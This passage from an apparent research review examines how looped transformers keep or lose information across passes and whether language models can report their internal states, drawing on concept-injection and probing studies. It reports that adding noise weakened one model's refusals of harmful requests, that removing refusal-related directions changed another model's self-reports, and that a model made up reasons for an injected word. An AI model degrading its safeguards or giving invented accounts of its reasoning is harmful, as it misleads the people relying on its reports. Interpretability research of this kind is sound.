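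In practice, the matrix shrinks some directions more than others. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the long-run factor by which the slowest-fading direction shrinks per pass. Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.52 for Rec-OLMo and 0.45 for a third retrofitted model, TinyLlama. At 0.52, about 4% of a write would remain after five passes. They also measured 0.24 for Huginn, but warn that the equation does not hold for Huginn or Ouro because both models rescale the state itself.

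Some of this fading is present before training. Blayney and colleagues proved that standard random starting weights give a wide model a spectral radius below 1. For the common Xavier scheme, their formula gives about 0.82.

A looped model that keeps its whole state from one pass to the next can become unstable when it runs for more passes than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues tested this in a 140-million-parameter version of Parcae. They replaced A, which sets how much of the state each pass keeps, with a single number and trained separate models with values from 0.25 to 1. Training used about eight passes on average and never more than 16. With A at 1, the state kept growing when the researchers ran more passes than that, and the model's predictions got worse. With A at 0.25, the state and the predictions both stayed stable up to 128 passes. The weights were tied in every version,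 so the difference came from A.

### What the layers add to this picture

The matrix A alone is a poor predictor of how long information lasts, because R can preserve what A would lose. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, measured their combined effect in small models. With random weights and A set to 0.3, the long-run factor by which each pass multiplied a small disturbance averaged 0.84 with R included. At that rate, 42% of the disturbance would remain after five passes, compared with 0.2% with A alone.

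A disturbance can also grow before it fades. Suppose the state has two numbers, and each pass multiplies both by 0.9 and then adds five times the old second number to the first. A disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9) and then (9, 0.81). Its first number peaks at about 19 after nine or ten passes, even though the spectral radius is 0.9. Buehlmaier found that some disturbances grew in the first step in every model that settled with a single value of A for the whole state.

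Another experiment tested whether a model could learn to carry information from one pass to the next when A was fixed at zero. Each token could attend only to itself and the token before it, so a symbol had to move along the sequence one position per pass. Models learned this task with A fixed at 0.5, at 0.02, and, in nine of ten training runs, at zero. With A at zero, R must have carried the symbol. The task is a limited test of memory, though, because no position had to hold the symbol for longer than one pass.

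Whether a model needs A also depends on how it was trained. When Buehlmaier varied the number of passes during training, models with A at 0.5 still learned the task, but those with A at 0.02 or zero did not. When he set A to zero in a model already trained with A near 0.5, accuracy on the longest gap fell from 100% to 14%. All the trained models were at most 32 numbers wide, so these results show what R can do but don't measure how much large language models rely on it.

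### When a loop loses its starting point

If a loop reaches the same end state from every starting state, the end state contains no information about where the loop started. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence. They compare two simple rules:

x_{t+1} = x_t + 1  and  x_{t+1} = (x_t + 1)/2.

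Starting the first rule at 0 and at 9 gives two sequences that always differ by 9. Under the second rule, the difference halves at each step, so it is less than 0.01 after ten steps, and both sequences approach the fixed point, 1.

A loop loses information about its starting state only when different starting states lead to the same end state. A loop can settle without losing any information, as with the rule x_{t+1} = x_t, which settles immediately because every state is a fixed point and preserves the starting state perfectly.

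A path-independent carry loop would give every prompt the same answer, because the prompt enters only as the starting state and every starting state leads to the same end state. A path-independent re-read loop can still depend on the prompt, because it reads the prompt again on every pass. But its state can lose the history of earlier passes. For example, a run that represented Japan on pass 2 and a run that never did could end in the same state. Later passes could not then recover that difference from the state, although the cached keys and values from pass 2 might still differ.

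Anil and colleagues measured path independence by running a model to its end state on one input, then running it again on the same input but starting from the end state of a different one, and checking whether it reached the same end state as before. On tasks such as solving mazes, models that did so more reliably also gained more from extra passes on harder problems. Training that encouraged path independence improved accuracy on these problems, and training that penalized it reduced accuracy. Losing information from earlier passes can help because an early mistake need not affect the final answer.

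Some looped models are designed to reach a fixed point. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) use an ordinary transformer to propose an output and a second, looped network to refine it until it stops changing. The loop receives the original proposal on every pass, which prevents it from settling on the same result for every input. Information in the proposal therefore stays available without the loop having to carry it from pass to pass.

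A stable fixed point doesn't have to contain the answer. Buehlmaier's trained model gave the right symbol only when the number of passes was within a few of the eight used in training. When he let it run until it reached a fixed point, it lost the answer.

### Which language models settle

The models that Blayney and colleagues found to settle (Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama) are all re-read loops, while Ouro-1.4B, which kept drifting, is a carry loop. Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test on more models, counting a token as settled if the last changes to its state were less than a quarter as large as the first.

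| Model | Kind of loop | Tokens that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, Rec-OLMo and Parcae | re-read | 98–100% |
| LoopUS | carry | about the same |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 93–96% |
| Ouro-1.4B with reasoning training | carry | 40–62% |
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 10–19% |

The high figure for Ouro-2.6B does not prove that the model reaches a fixed point, because the researchers ran it for only six passes. LoopUS, which has a built-in gate that smooths its state, shows that a loop can settle without receiving the prompt again. Its end state must still depend on its starting state, or its answers would not depend on the prompt.

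Blayney and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing untrained 12-layer models. Supplying the prompt on each pass made the state settle under most arrangements of normalization, and without it the state settled under none. Models with Ouro's arrangement were unstable even with the prompt. The arrangement of normalization can therefore prevent settling, although training may change this.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, show that training strongly affects how well a looped model handles extra passes. They trained two versions of Huginn's design for exactly five passes, both with tied weights and with the prompt supplied on every pass. They backpropagated the error signal through all five passes in the first version and through only the last two in the second. Running the first version for 64 passes raised its perplexity by over 25%, while the second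 version's rose by at most 2%. A likely explanation is that the full error signal trains early passes to produce states suited to a particular final pass, whereas the shorter one mainly trains the block to improve whatever state it receives.

Even in Huginn, tokens settle after different numbers of passes. Huang and colleagues found that some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and that a token's position was only weakly related to how many passes it needed. A token can therefore be close to its end state while the information it receives from earlier tokens is still changing.

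### Noise in the starting state

The earlier noise experiment, in which carry loops broke down and re-read loops did not, also shows how much a model depends on its starting state. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise only at the last token of the prompt. Ouro's answers stayed intact when the noise was as large as the state, and LoopUS's stayed intact when it was half the size of the state.

With noise twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of safety-related requests, compared with 73% normally. Of 73 answers that were no longer refusals, 12 followed the harmful request, 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 began a reasoning trace without reaching an answer. When the noise was four times as large as the state, carry models often wrote about unrelated mathematics or programming. The researchers call this prompt amnesia and argue that the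 noise erased the prompt from the only place the model had stored it.

That explanation is probably too strong, because the noise did not affect the states of earlier tokens, and attention could still have read most of the prompt from them. The damaged last token may have produced queries that no longer retrieved the right information, which would produce the same observed result.

The test itself partly creates the contrast with re-read loops, because the noise damages the prompt only in carry loops. Comparing how well the two designs handle a damaged prompt would require adding noise to Huginn's encoded prompt too. LoopUS is more informative. It settled as reliably as the re-read models but was as fragile as Ouro, so a loop that settles can still depend heavily on where it starts.

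### Changing Huginn's prompt partway through

Concepts can stay readable in Huginn for many passes. When Wang and Reid gave it the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo was readable by the second or third of its 16 passes and stayed readable until the last. The state could have stored Tokyo throughout, or each pass could have recomputed it from the prompt.

Wang and Reid first weakened the encoded prompt partway through the loop and left the state alone. At a quarter of its normal strength or less, none of eight prompts gave the original next token, even when the researchers weakened the encoded prompt only during the last four passes. At three-quarters strength, seven or eight still did. When they removed the encoded prompt from pass 8 onwards, the correct answer's median rank in the lens readout worsened from 11 on pass 7 to 2,749 on pass 8, and then to about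 40,000, which is no better than chance.

This test alone doesn't prove that the state stored nothing. Huginn never trained without a prompt, so removing the prompt may have disrupted the computation that would have preserved the answer. Swapping the prompt avoids much of this problem because the loop still receives a normal input.

For the swap, the researchers used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, and replaced each prompt with the other at different points in the loop. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the swap came as late as pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one reached or approached the top rank within about four. Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing its answer and to retain its earlier work for only about two passes.

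The two-pass estimate applies to an answer that the new prompt contradicts. Information that doesn't conflict with the prompt might last longer, and a weak trace of the old answer could remain without affecting the output. Three pairs of prompts are also a small sample. But the swaps rule out the simplest kind of memory, in which the model finds Tokyo once and keeps it until the end.

### Edits that Ouro undoes

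Ouro can undo changes to its state even though it has no fresh copy of the prompt to recompute from. Wang and Reid tested this with the same concept swaps they had used on Qwen, applying each swap across the middle layers of one or more passes.

| Passes edited in Ouro | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

The early and late edits failed for different reasons. When an edit on pass 2 failed, later passes had undone it. The new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of pass 2 to 44 by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place. An edit on pass 4 had no later pass to undo it, but the original answer was already established by then, and in failed trials the new answer reached a median rank of only 11.

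Ouro must have kept enough information from the prompt to work out the original answer again, which is partly why the edit disappeared. That information could be in other directions of the same state or in the states of other tokens.

Removing a concept produced a similar result. When the researchers removed one concept's direction on pass 2 alone, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, but only six did when they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each state. Removing ten random directions left 87 to 97% of answers correct across the three models, so the damage came from what the best-reconstructing directions contained. Those directions probably included some of the information that Ouro would otherwise have used to rebuild the missing concept.

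Huginn could recover with less information in its state. Removing ten directions shortly before pass 12 left 27 of 28 answers correct, because Huginn could restore the missing information from the prompt over the remaining four passes. Removing them shortly before the end left none correct. Replacing a concept worked in only 13% of trials, and an edit before pass 12 alone worked in 3%. These low rates are harder to interpret, partly because Huginn answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit.

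With the edit covering all the later passes, Ouro's 38% is statistically indistinguishable from Qwen's 42%. But the researchers held Qwen's edit in place from layer 24 to layer 48, so the 42% doesn't measure how long an untied model keeps a single change. Qwen's later layers might also restore the original answer from the rest of the state. Testing this would require editing only the first few layers in the edited range, similar to the pass-2 test in Ouro.

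### Earlier steps in a chain

Training can also change how long a loop keeps its intermediate results. Massoli and colleagues examined two models that Kohli and colleagues had trained to follow chains of facts. One always used six passes in training, and the other used between two and eight.

In the six-pass model, linear probes could still identify earlier entities in the chain after later ones had appeared, but in the other model the earlier entities became harder to identify as the chain progressed. That model also reached the end of the chain sooner, first answering 80% of six-fact questions correctly after two passes, while the six-pass model took four.

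The second model also trained on longer chains, with up to 22 facts compared with 13 for the first, and for about five times as many epochs. The comparison therefore does not establish that varying the number of passes teaches a loop to clear out old results. When Massoli and colleagues trained new models and compared them at the same stage, the variable-pass models were no longer consistently faster. They were up to one pass faster on short chains and up to one pass slower on the longest. The researchers did not report whether earlier entities faded in these matched models. Probes can also miss information that a model has stored in a nonlinear form.

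Earlier entities may no longer affect the answer even when they can still be read from the model's state. The researchers replaced the six-pass model's state at one token with a state from a chain that had reached the same entity through different earlier ones, and the model almost always kept its answer. The rest of the computation therefore hardly depended on the earlier entities at that token.

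### What tying contributes

Tying weights does not by itself make old information fade. A plain carry loop has the same identity matrix as an untied stack, and an untied stack would lose old writes just as quickly if each layer halved the state before adding to it. The Parcae experiment shows that loops with tied weights can keep very different amounts of their old state.

Weight tying limits how selectively a model can forget. An untied stack can shrink a direction at layer 10 and preserve it at every later layer. A loop applies the same A on every pass, so a direction that shrinks by half on one pass will shrink by half on every pass unless R restores it. An attention head that clears old information will also run again on the next pass, although the state may have changed enough by then that it no longer does so. These limits follow from the equations, and the experiments did not measure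 how much they matter in practice.

Huginn's short memory has more to do with injection, because the model receives the prompt again and can recover an intermediate result after discarding it. Injection does not force the model to discard results, since R can preserve information even when A is small. Huginn's rescaling after each layer also shrinks earlier writes, and its training rewards it for reaching the same answer from random starting states and over varying numbers of passes.

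Wang and Reid attribute the undoing of edits in Ouro to supervision at the end of each pass, which is also how they explain the loss of Italy at the boundary. Their comparison with Huginn cannot separate this effect from that of injection, so they suggest training small models that differ only in whether they receive the prompt on every pass. Repeating the edits in an untied version of each model would also show how much of the recovery depends on reusing the same weights.

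## Whether looped models report their internal states better

When a researcher alters a concept on one pass, Ouro's later passes can often restore the original answer from the rest of the state. The same layers might also help the model tell a user what its state contains. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) proposed in *Loop as a Bridge* that the extra passes in a looped model could let it perceive and monitor its own representations.

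The argument resembles the one for two-hop questions. An untied model may form a concept only after the layers that could report it have run, but a looped model runs those layers again on the next pass. The looped layers also receive states from every pass during training, so they may learn to read a wider range of states.

### What a true self-report requires

Suppose a model answers "euro" to the riddle about the boot-shaped country, and a user then asks which country it had in mind. "Italy" would be correct, but the model could produce that answer by solving the riddle again, as anyone reading the prompt could. A true report has to use the model's internal state, so that state must represent Italy, the layers that produce the report must be able to read that representation, and the representation must cause the model to answer "Italy".

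In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets two conditions besides accuracy and this causal link. The influence must stay inside the model, so a model that works out what it was thinking from its own earlier text doesn't count. The model must also represent that it has the thought before it says so. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love", the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without registering anything about its own state. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments test this last condition only indirectly.

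A model's states often contain information long before the model learns to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the untied model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its states at one of them. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a linear probe to identify it from the state at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the same as guessing. By the end of training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

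Before any training, a probe identified the altered sentence 37% of the time. The architecture alone carries some trace of the change to later tokens, but the model has to learn to use it. The trained model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers added the vector at the seventh layer instead of the first, so a failure in one set-up is weak evidence that a model can't report its states at all.

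Probes find unreported information in Ouro too. Kirin read the states of a version of Ouro-2.6B over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic problems, before it had stated an answer. When one attempt at a problem would turn out right and another wrong, a probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But Kirin's attempts to use this signal to improve the model's answers all failed, and nothing in the experiments indicates that Ouro uses it. Probes on a standard transformer also ranked finished answers, so this kind of information doesn't require looping.

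### Injected concepts in untied models

Concept injection lets researchers test whether a model's internal state causes its report, because they know what they put into the state. Lindsey told several Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. To get a direction for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's state after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average state for other words. A trial succeeded only if the model said it noticed a thought before using the word, and then named the right concept.

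Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through its layers. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey warns that even in its successful reports, the model may have invented other details, such as how the thought felt.

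That control with unrelated questions is even more important for smaller models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked small models questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" during an injection. The injection made the models more likely to answer "yes" in general, which explained the whole increase in "yes" answers about injected thoughts.

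A model may also notice that something is unusual without knowing what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying the injected concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matched change to the input. On their account, the models may be detecting anomalies in general, without special access to their own states.

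Low detection rates can also understate how well a model detects its internal states, since training may teach it to deny having thoughts. When Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removed refusal-related directions from Gemma 3-27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its rate of false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. Differences in detection rates between models can therefore reflect how developers trained them to talk about themselves, as well as how well they can read their internal states.

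### Reaching earlier states through the cache

None of these models has a loop, but a later token in an untied model can still read an earlier token's state by attending to the keys and values computed from it. Lindsey found signs of this by forcing Claude to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asking whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into Claude's states before the forced answer, Claude more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the answer had no such effect.

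Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested the cache on its own. They added a concept's direction to layers 21 to 42 of the untied model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it had detected a thought. The opening's text was fixed, so the injection couldn't change any words, and only the cached keys and values could carry the concept to the model's answer.

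When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how information moves through a transformer and summarized Lindsey's results. The probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. According to the logit lens, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, but the last two or three layers sharply reduced it.

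The cache also carried some information about the concept. When the model had to choose among nine concepts, its answers contained 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of a possible 3.17. A general tendency to say "yes" does not easily explain this. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected concept may simply have persisted and influenced the choice, without the model recognizing it as an injection.

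The document's effect varied a lot. When the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model was most accurate, at 84%, with meaningless filler text. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, mainly because the model claimed to detect a thought in 97% of the trials without one. A prompt can evidently bring out a report that the model would otherwise suppress, but it can also produce a false one.

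Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how models produce this kind of report. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in three untied models and asked for the token's label, or "none". One group of attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. After an injection, these later heads attended more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected the heads' attention to a different candidate, that candidate became the model's most common answer.

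A model can therefore report an earlier state without looping, but looping could make more of that state available. In an untied model, the keys and values that layer 17 caches cannot include anything layer 30 wrote. In a looped model, layer 17's keys and values on the second pass can reflect what layer 30 added on the first, and the same reporting heads could use that information. The architecture allows this, but only experiments can show whether trained looped models do it.

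### Ouro's judgments and its probes

Chen and colleagues first tested whether extra passes bring Ouro's outputs closer to what its states contain. They ran the 1.4B and 2.6B models and their reasoning versions for one to eight passes each. The models were asked to judge whether answers to users were safe and whether solutions to math problems were correct. The researchers also trained linear probes, using 16,000 examples for each task, to make the same judgments from states 80% of the way through the layers.

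They measured the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. A sufficiently good probe could always match the model's judgment, because the model computes its words from its final state and a probe could do the same. A positive gap therefore suggests that the state contains information the model does not express.

The gap generally narrowed with more passes, as the hypothesis predicts. Ouro's stated judgments tended to improve, but the probes also slowly got worse. Suppose the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 65% while the probe's falls from 85% to 80%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15, but only half of that change comes from the model's improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that looping may narrow the gap partly by making the internal states less informative.

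Some of the decline in the probes' performance may come from running Ouro beyond the four passes used in training, which also makes its predictions worse. Within four passes, Kirin found the opposite trend at layer 8, where a probe's accuracy at choosing the best of several finished answers rose from 40% on the first pass to 56% on the second and 63% on the third. The two studies used different tasks and layers, so they don't establish that later passes generally lose information.

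This comparison also tests self-report only loosely. Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the mathematics solutions, and the safety examples came from an existing dataset. Ouro was checking text that anyone could read, so its judgments could improve because extra passes gave it more computation. To show that Ouro had become better at reading its own states, researchers would need to change the information the probe found and check whether Ouro's judgment changed with it.

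### Injecting a concept into one pass of Ouro

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the states by injecting directions for 50 concepts, which they computed much as Lindsey had. They injected each direction into one pass at a time, tried directions taken from every pass, and ran 64 trials per concept. They used a separate language model to grade whether Ouro detected an injection and whether it named the right concept. To correct for false claims, they subtracted the rate at which Ouro reported a thought when they had not injected one.

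Detection tended to increase as Ouro ran more passes, but injections closer to the last pass were more likely to succeed. Ouro became better at naming the concept only when the injection came on the last pass. Chen and colleagues had expected extra passes to give the model repeated chances to detect an early injection. They conclude that Ouro's access to its own representations remained mostly limited to the final pass.

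One reason may be that Ouro's later passes undo early changes to the state, as they did when Wang and Reid swapped concepts. The concept may have disappeared before the model began to form its report. That would still count against the hypothesis in practice, because a reader that runs on every pass doesn't help if earlier passes have already removed the concept.

Success on the last pass may not be a true self-report either. If the researchers injected at the depth from which they took the directions, as Lindsey did, Ouro-2.6B had only about ten layers left before the output. An injection that late can push the model directly towards the concept's word. Lindsey saw this in Claude, where late injections sometimes made it mention a concept without recognizing the injection.

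Subtracting false claims also doesn't fully correct for a bias towards "yes", because the injection itself can cause the bias. Hahami and colleagues found this bias in small models by asking unrelated questions during the injection. Chen and colleagues did not report such a control for Ouro, which is also small, so the results for naming concepts are more informative than those for detection.

### Replacing a concept and adding a new one

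Wang and Reid ran two tests that Gurnee and colleagues had designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the swap test, the model thinks of an item, such as a sport. Before it answers, the researchers replace the item's lens direction with that of another item, then check whether the second item is among the model's five most likely answers.

In the second test, Wang and Reid injected a concept the model was not already using. They added a word's lens direction to the states of the user's instruction, asked the model to name what it was thinking of, and recorded how highly it ranked the injected word as its answer. This test measures whether the model can name the concept, but not whether it notices anything unusual.

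| Model | Replacement in top five | Replacement ranked first | New concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 98% | 98% | 0 of 97 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 80% | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 49% | none |

Huginn did best on the first test but failed the second, where none of the 97 new concepts reached its top 100 words at any injection strength. The injections still improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. Qwen's best result was a rank of 173. Ouro and its reasoning version each ranked the new concept first in 31% of cases at the highest strength.

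As Wang and Reid increased the strength, the rank of the word "lightning" improved steadily from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro and went from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen. In Huginn, it went from 15,969 to 3,755 at the smallest strength and improved little after that.

The first test shows that a concept in the state can control the answer, but it may do so only by changing a word the model is about to say. Another of Wang and Reid's experiments supports this reading. When they removed the answer word's direction from the state, Huginn kept none of its correct answers, Ouro kept 19% and Qwen kept 53%. The models that depended most on that direction were also the easiest to redirect with a swap. Huginn's 98% is therefore good evidence that its word directions control its output, but weaker evidence that it can report on its state.

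The second test is closer to a self-report because the injected concept has no role in the task and must reach the answer from earlier tokens. But the injection might also make the concept's word more likely everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by giving it an answer that began with a claim to have detected a thought. When they injected "lightning" into the user's message, the model named lightning where the answer called for the concept, but not earlier in the answer. The same check on Ouro would make its 31% easier to interpret.

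### Supervision of every pass as an explanation

Wang and Reid suggest that Ouro can name new concepts because its developers supervised the output of every pass. Huginn and Qwen had no such supervision, and Qwen's much larger size did not make up for it. This explanation fits the fact that Ouro's state at loop boundaries takes a form that the output head can read. If a pass turns an injected concept into something close to a word, later passes may carry it to the answer more easily.

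Supervising every pass can't be the only way to get this ability, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, a feedforward model with no passes to supervise, named the injected concept in most trials of the original experiment. Claude also has far more training than Ouro in following instructions and answering questions about itself. Supervision might still help small models gain an ability that larger or differently trained models learn another way.

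Wang and Reid (2026) provide further counterexamples in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They studied Mamba models, which carry a running state from one token to the next and don't loop over their layers. An injected concept ranked first in 49 of 101 trials with Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 with Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention. The running state may have given the concept another way to influence the answer, so these results don't rule out a role for supervision in transformers.

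The injections also differed in ways that could have favoured Ouro. Wang and Reid chose a range of layers for each model based on where its lens directions were effective. In Ouro, the range covered 17 layers on each of passes two to four, or 51 layer applications, compared with 25 in Qwen. Huginn received the prompt again on every pass, which tends to restore its original state. Wang and Reid used only one pretrained model of each design, as in their other experiments, so differences other than supervision could explain the result.

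Wang and Reid's injection continued through the last pass, so Ouro's 31% didn't require a concept from pass two to persist until the answer. This result would agree with the failure of early injections in the study by Chen and colleagues if most of the effect came from pass four. Researchers could check this by repeating Wang and Reid's test with an injection on one pass at a time.

The choice of injected direction may also matter. Wang and Reid used lens directions, which reflect how a state affects the model's words. Chen and colleagues used the difference between average states, which contains much besides lens directions. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that injecting only the small part of such a vector made up of lens directions produced reports almost as often as injecting pure lens directions. Injecting the rest of the vector produced few reports, even at several times the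 strength. If Ouro is similar, much of what Chen and colleagues injected would have had little effect on its reports.

Finally, the two studies measured success differently. A concept can rank first as the next word in a sentence the researchers designed to call for one, yet never appear in a free answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" The free answer requires the model to detect the injected concept and report it. Lindsey found that none of the base models (those not trained as assistants) in the original experiments did this better than chance. Two of the four Ouro models that Chen and colleagues tested were also base models.

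These experiments do not establish that weight tying improves self-reports. The only evidence from varying the number of passes within a model is the increase in detection that Chen and colleagues found, which is hard to interpret because they did not control for a bias toward answering "yes". A direct test would compare looped and untied models with the same unrolled depth, the same training, and supervision at matching depths. If the untied model named injected concepts as often as the looped one, supervision would explain the result without weight tying.

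### Reporting a result and reporting how it was reached

Even a model that reliably reported the concepts in its state might be unable to explain how it arrived at them. Similarly, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 review that people can describe what they decided, but that their explanations often miss what influenced the decision.

Lindsey's "bread" experiment is a clear example in a language model. After Lindsey injected the concept into its earlier states, Claude accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Claude's answer depended on a concept that was in those states, so part of the report had a basis, but its explanation was wrong because the concept was there only through the injection.

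Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they told Qwen that they had changed its weights, although they had actually changed its activations. Qwen detected the intervention about as well as it did with the correct description. It had some information that a concept was unusually prominent, but apparently none about the cause.

A looped model faces a similar difficulty because each pass receives the previous pass's results but not the attention patterns and neuron activations that produced them. If the first pass identifies Italy, the second may be able to read and report that, but it cannot directly read which words of the riddle a particular head attended to, or how strongly.

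Some attention patterns leave traces in a head's output. In the models that Zou and colleagues studied, the outputs of the heads that selected a position formed separate clusters for different positions, so a later layer could tell roughly where a head had attended. A model that had learned to read this trace could report that position truthfully, at least roughly. If two patterns produce the same output, a later layer cannot use that output to tell them apart.

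A model without a trace can still infer what it probably did. If a user asks which part of the riddle led it to Italy, it might answer "the country shaped like a boot", because no other phrase points there. That answer would probably be right, but another model reading the same prompt could give it too. The answer would also stay the same if the model had reached Italy in some unusual way, which is when a user would most need an accurate account.

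However, a looped model might recompute a head's earlier attention pattern instead of having to store it, because the same head runs again on pass two with the same query and key matrices. Wang and Reid's lenses provide some support, since maps fitted to different passes are similar, and nearly identical in Huginn's later passes. A component that had learned to interpret what a head does on one pass might then be able to do so on another.

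But the head would need the same inputs to reproduce the pattern, and pass one has changed the state. The recomputed pattern would also be internal to pass two, so some head would still have to write a description of it to the state. And the model would need to distinguish what the head did earlier from what it is doing now.

Researchers could test the reply with a prompt that states the same fact in two sentences. They would force the relevant attention heads to read the fact from one of the sentences on the first pass, then ask the model which sentence it had used. If its report followed the forced choice, the first pass must have left information about that choice that the model could later read. If the model had recomputed the attention pattern without the forcing, it would name the sentence those heads normally attend to, even when they had read the other one.

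That second outcome could also come from guessing based on the prompt. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to change the same heads' patterns on pass two, keep the answer to the original question the same, and see whether the report changed. They would also need to test an untied model of the same depth and training. If that model could report its earlier attention just as well, recomputation with shared weights would not explain the reports.
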